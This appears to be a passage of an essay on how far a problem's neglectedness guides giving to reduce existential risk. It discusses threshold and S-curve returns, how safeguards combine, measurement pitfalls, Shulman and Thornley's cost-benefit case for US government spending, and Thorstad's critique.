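These explanations are good. They would lead people to spend too little even if excellent projects were available, so the small budget is only weak evidence that there are none. But the small budget isn't evidence that such projects exist either, because a global public good that money couldn't help provide would be just as underfunded.

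The explanations are also much less useful to a donor choosing between projects within the field. The large foundations that pay for work on existential risk care about future generations and know the projects. If one of them has examined two AI safety groups and given the first far less than the second, it probably thought the first group was worse, and short-sighted politics doesn't explain the difference.

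Bostrom suggested that a major catastrophe, short of an existential one, might eventually push people to take existential risk seriously. COVID-19 partly tested this idea, and the result was discouraging. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American funding to prevent future pandemics hardly rose afterwards. The Build Back Better bill originally included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but legislators cut it before the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act. COVID-19 had just shown voters and politicians how much harm a pandemic could do, so ignorance of the danger can't fully explain the neglect.

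### Do the causes of neglect make the problem harder?

Bostrom lists the same barriers to studying existential risk and to reducing it, but their effect varies from one risk to another.

Asteroids are the easy case. Bostrom notes that any country with a space industry could build a defence for the whole planet. Each country would prefer another to pay, which helps to explain low spending, but once one pays, the others can't undo the work by refusing to contribute.

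Arms races are much harder to prevent. Bostrom thinks that avoiding them may require every state to take part, because a single defector could cancel the benefits for everyone. The temptation to leave the sacrifices to others is itself the problem. A donor can pay for diplomacy or for research on how to verify an agreement, but can't simply buy the last country's cooperation like a telescope.

Researchers have few suitable methods for studying the biggest risks. This might mean that the first to try something new will make easy discoveries, or that they will spend years finding nothing to measure.

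The cause of neglect also affects how long the neglect will last, and therefore what kind of work is most useful. People may start to take a danger seriously quite quickly once they can see it, as many have with AI. An early donor to such a problem may achieve most by drawing in others. Indifference to people who don't yet exist will probably last longer, so a problem neglected for that reason may need committed funders for decades.

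### When the first dollars achieve little

The neglectedness argument also assumes diminishing returns, which a new field may not have yet. saulius (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, gives examples from animal welfare, such as fish sold as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody works on these problems, so anyone who starts must build up the knowledge from scratch, run an organisation staffed entirely by beginners and persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of. A donor to suicide hotlines, by contrast, can pay experienced people to do more of what they already do.

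In a podcast interview that saulius quotes, the philosopher Will MacAskill said returns follow an "S curve", rising at first and diminishing later. His example was war between great powers, which people agree is important but don't know how to work on. If he is right, funders should develop a few new fields properly instead of giving a little to each. MacAskill also thought the S curve was a reason to continue with AI, where people had already done the groundwork.

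Set-up costs are a serious concern for someone with $10,000 to spend on an untouched problem. But saulius calls them only a minor argument against starting new causes, and they are a weak objection to funding work on existential risk as a whole, because the $100 million a year that Ord estimated in 2020 could already support many organisations. They are a stronger objection to funding new branches of the field, such as preventing the creation of mirror bacteria.

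#### Thresholds

Some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi imagines two donors who can each support either an ordinary project or an institutional reform. The ordinary project does 0.6 units of good with one donor and 1 unit with two. The reform does 2 units if both donors support it, but nothing if only one does. Each donor might compare what a single contribution would achieve on its own, choose the ordinary project and miss the better option.

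Broi suspects that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, could make this mistake because they are used to taking the easiest opportunities first. Reforms with a threshold might require them to save up money or coordinate their giving. He doesn't claim that any particular reform would be the best use of their money, and he admits that uncontroversial examples of increasing returns are hard to find.

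He also concedes that a threshold matters less if nobody knows where it is. Suppose a campaign for a treaty needs between $1 million and $10 million to succeed, and each whole million in that range is equally likely to be the threshold. Each million spent then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, so the first is worth as much as the last. If lower thresholds are more likely, the expected returns diminish, even though the campaign itself either succeeds or fails.

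Neglect can be a poor guide to tasks that bring most of their benefit on completion, such as inventing a vaccine. Making a very powerful AI system safe might be another, if a design that is almost right is as dangerous as one that is badly wrong. A small budget may then only mean that success is a long way off, and a nearly finished project with a large budget may be the better choice. But when nobody knows how much work remains, extra effort still raises the chance of finishing in time.

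#### How defences combine

For existential risk, the pattern of returns also depends on whether different safeguards block the same path to disaster. In a hypothetical example from Shulman and Thornley, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point, so returns diminish.

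Safeguards on separate paths have the opposite pattern. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of releasing a pathogen that would kill everyone. Securing the first laboratory cuts the overall risk from about 65% to 61%. Securing the tenth, once the others are safe, cuts it from 10% to zero. But if each laboratory's risk is 1%, securing the first cuts the overall risk by 0.9 percentage points and securing the tenth cuts it by 1 point, which is nearly the same. Increasing returns of this kind matter only if the total risk is very high.

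Feng restricts the neglectedness criterion to work whose benefits are modular, additive and independent. His example is bed nets, since a net protects the people who sleep under it whatever happens to other nets. Much existential risk work doesn't fit that description. A useful result in AI safety, for example, may make many later projects more productive. Diminishing returns are still a reasonable guess for the field as a whole, which contains many projects at different stages, but they are a poor guide to what one new organisation will achieve.

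### What exactly is neglected?

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguishes three ways people use the word "neglected". It can mean that extra resources would pay for promising work, that one cares about a problem much more than society does, or that few people and dollars are going towards it. The first is what matters, but the other two are easier to measure, so people tend to use them as substitutes. Oesterheld argues that it is difficult to infer the value of an extra dollar from these substitutes, because returns diminish at different rates on different problems. A budget of $10 million would cover half the useful work on a problem that needs $20 million, but only 0.05% of it on one that needs $20 billion.

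Future spending is another complication he discusses. Two existential risks with the same budget today can be neglected to very different degrees, depending on when they might arrive. Later generations will have time to work on a danger that is a century away, so today's budget may be a tiny fraction of the eventual total. But money spent twenty years from now will be too late for a danger that arrives within ten.

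The boundaries of a problem also affect how neglected it appears. If a $10 billion field contains a topic that receives $100 million, that topic is 100 times as neglected as the whole field. But if the topic accounts for only a hundredth of the harm, it is no better an opportunity than the whole field, because the problem has shrunk as much as the budget. A narrow topic is a better opportunity only if its share of the problem is larger than its share of the money. Ord claims this is true of research on extreme warming.

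*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 post about errors in rough calculations based on the three factors, describes the related mistake of counting the whole of a problem when people today can influence only a small part of it. The question of how humanity should divide up the resources of space, for example, is enormous and almost completely neglected. Multiplying the value of many galaxies by a high neglectedness score gives a huge number, although there may be very little useful work to do now. *ITN 201* recommends counting only the part of the problem that present methods could solve, or estimating cost-effectiveness directly.

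Oesterheld also worries about double counting. A researcher might rate a problem as highly tractable because nobody has yet taken the easy opportunities, then raise its score again because it is neglected, which counts the same fact twice. The three-factor formula defines tractability in a way that avoids this, but people who score the factors by intuition can easily forget the definition.

Neglectedness is still meaningful despite these problems. A careful user can state the boundary, estimate future spending and keep the factors separate, but doing so removes much of the simplicity that made the budget attractive as a measure.

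### Looking at the options directly

Someone who knows what a project costs and what it would achieve doesn't need to ask how neglected the problem is, except to check that nobody else is about to fund it. Shulman and Thornley attempt this kind of direct assessment for the United States government, using standard cost-benefit analysis.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take their risk estimates for the next hundred years mainly from Ord. Treating the risks as independent gives a combined chance of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. With a world population of nearly nine billion, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

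They then propose measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion in total over ten years. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to look for new pathogens in water, and research on AI safety. Another is Ord's proposal to give the Biological Weapons Convention $80 million a year, nearly forty times its 2024 budget.

| Danger | Estimated risk over 100 years | Cost of the measures over 10 years |
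|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 10% | Up to $10 billion |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | About $300 billion |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | Up to $10 billion |

The largest risk gets about 3% of the itemised cost. This may not be a mistake, since vaccines and monitoring networks cost more than research. But it shows how far the costs of available projects can differ from a budget divided in proportion to risk.

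Shulman and Thornley value the benefits using the amounts people pay to reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average, which is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. Cutting the decade's risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. Even if all the benefits came at the end of the decade and the government discounted them at 7% a year, they would be worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive, so the case doesn't depend on future generations.

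The weakest step is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley do not demonstrate. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The measures would break even at about 0.06 points. But the assumption's plausibility depends on the level of risk. A cut of 0.1 points removes about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk, which sounds feasible. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the same measures would have to remove more than half of it.

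Their argument about ordinary pandemics is more secure. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Reducing the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. This calculation supports most of the proposed spending without relying on any estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe.

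Shulman and Thornley make a good case for much more government spending, but they don't show that a donor should fund the same measures rather than other charities. On their cautious assumptions, spending $400 billion would save five million lives worldwide in expectation, or one for every $80,000. With the 0.5-point estimate, the cost per life falls to $16,000. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. Some measures on the list must be much better value than the average, and the calculation leaves out smaller disasters and future generations. Still, the comparison shows why donors who favour existential risk usually appeal to the far future.

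The analysis also suggests that a small budget is a useful reason to look more closely at a problem, since nobody can study every problem this way. Once a problem has been studied, knowing its budget adds little. But if the key number in the study is a guess, as it is here, a direct estimate may be no more reliable than a general rule about diminishing returns.

### If reducing the risk is worth less than it seems

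Neglect can't make up for a benefit that is far smaller than people think. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are much too high. Bostrom, for instance, treats a tiny reduction in risk as a chance of securing the next billion years, but for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Work done now mainly reduces the risk in this century, and a later catastrophe could still destroy the future it saved. Thorstad applies this to an earlier estimate that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. If the total risk is 20% per century and the programme reduces only this century's risk, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about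 $100 for the best global health charities. He adds that if birth rates stay low, only 20 to 30 billion more people may ever be born. The main reply is that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall and stay very low. Surviving this century would then secure a long future, which would restore much of the value Thorstad removes from the estimates. But today's small budgets aren't evidence that the danger will pass, so the reply has to be supported in some other way. Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending doesn't depend on the danger passing, because it counts mainly the lives of people already alive.
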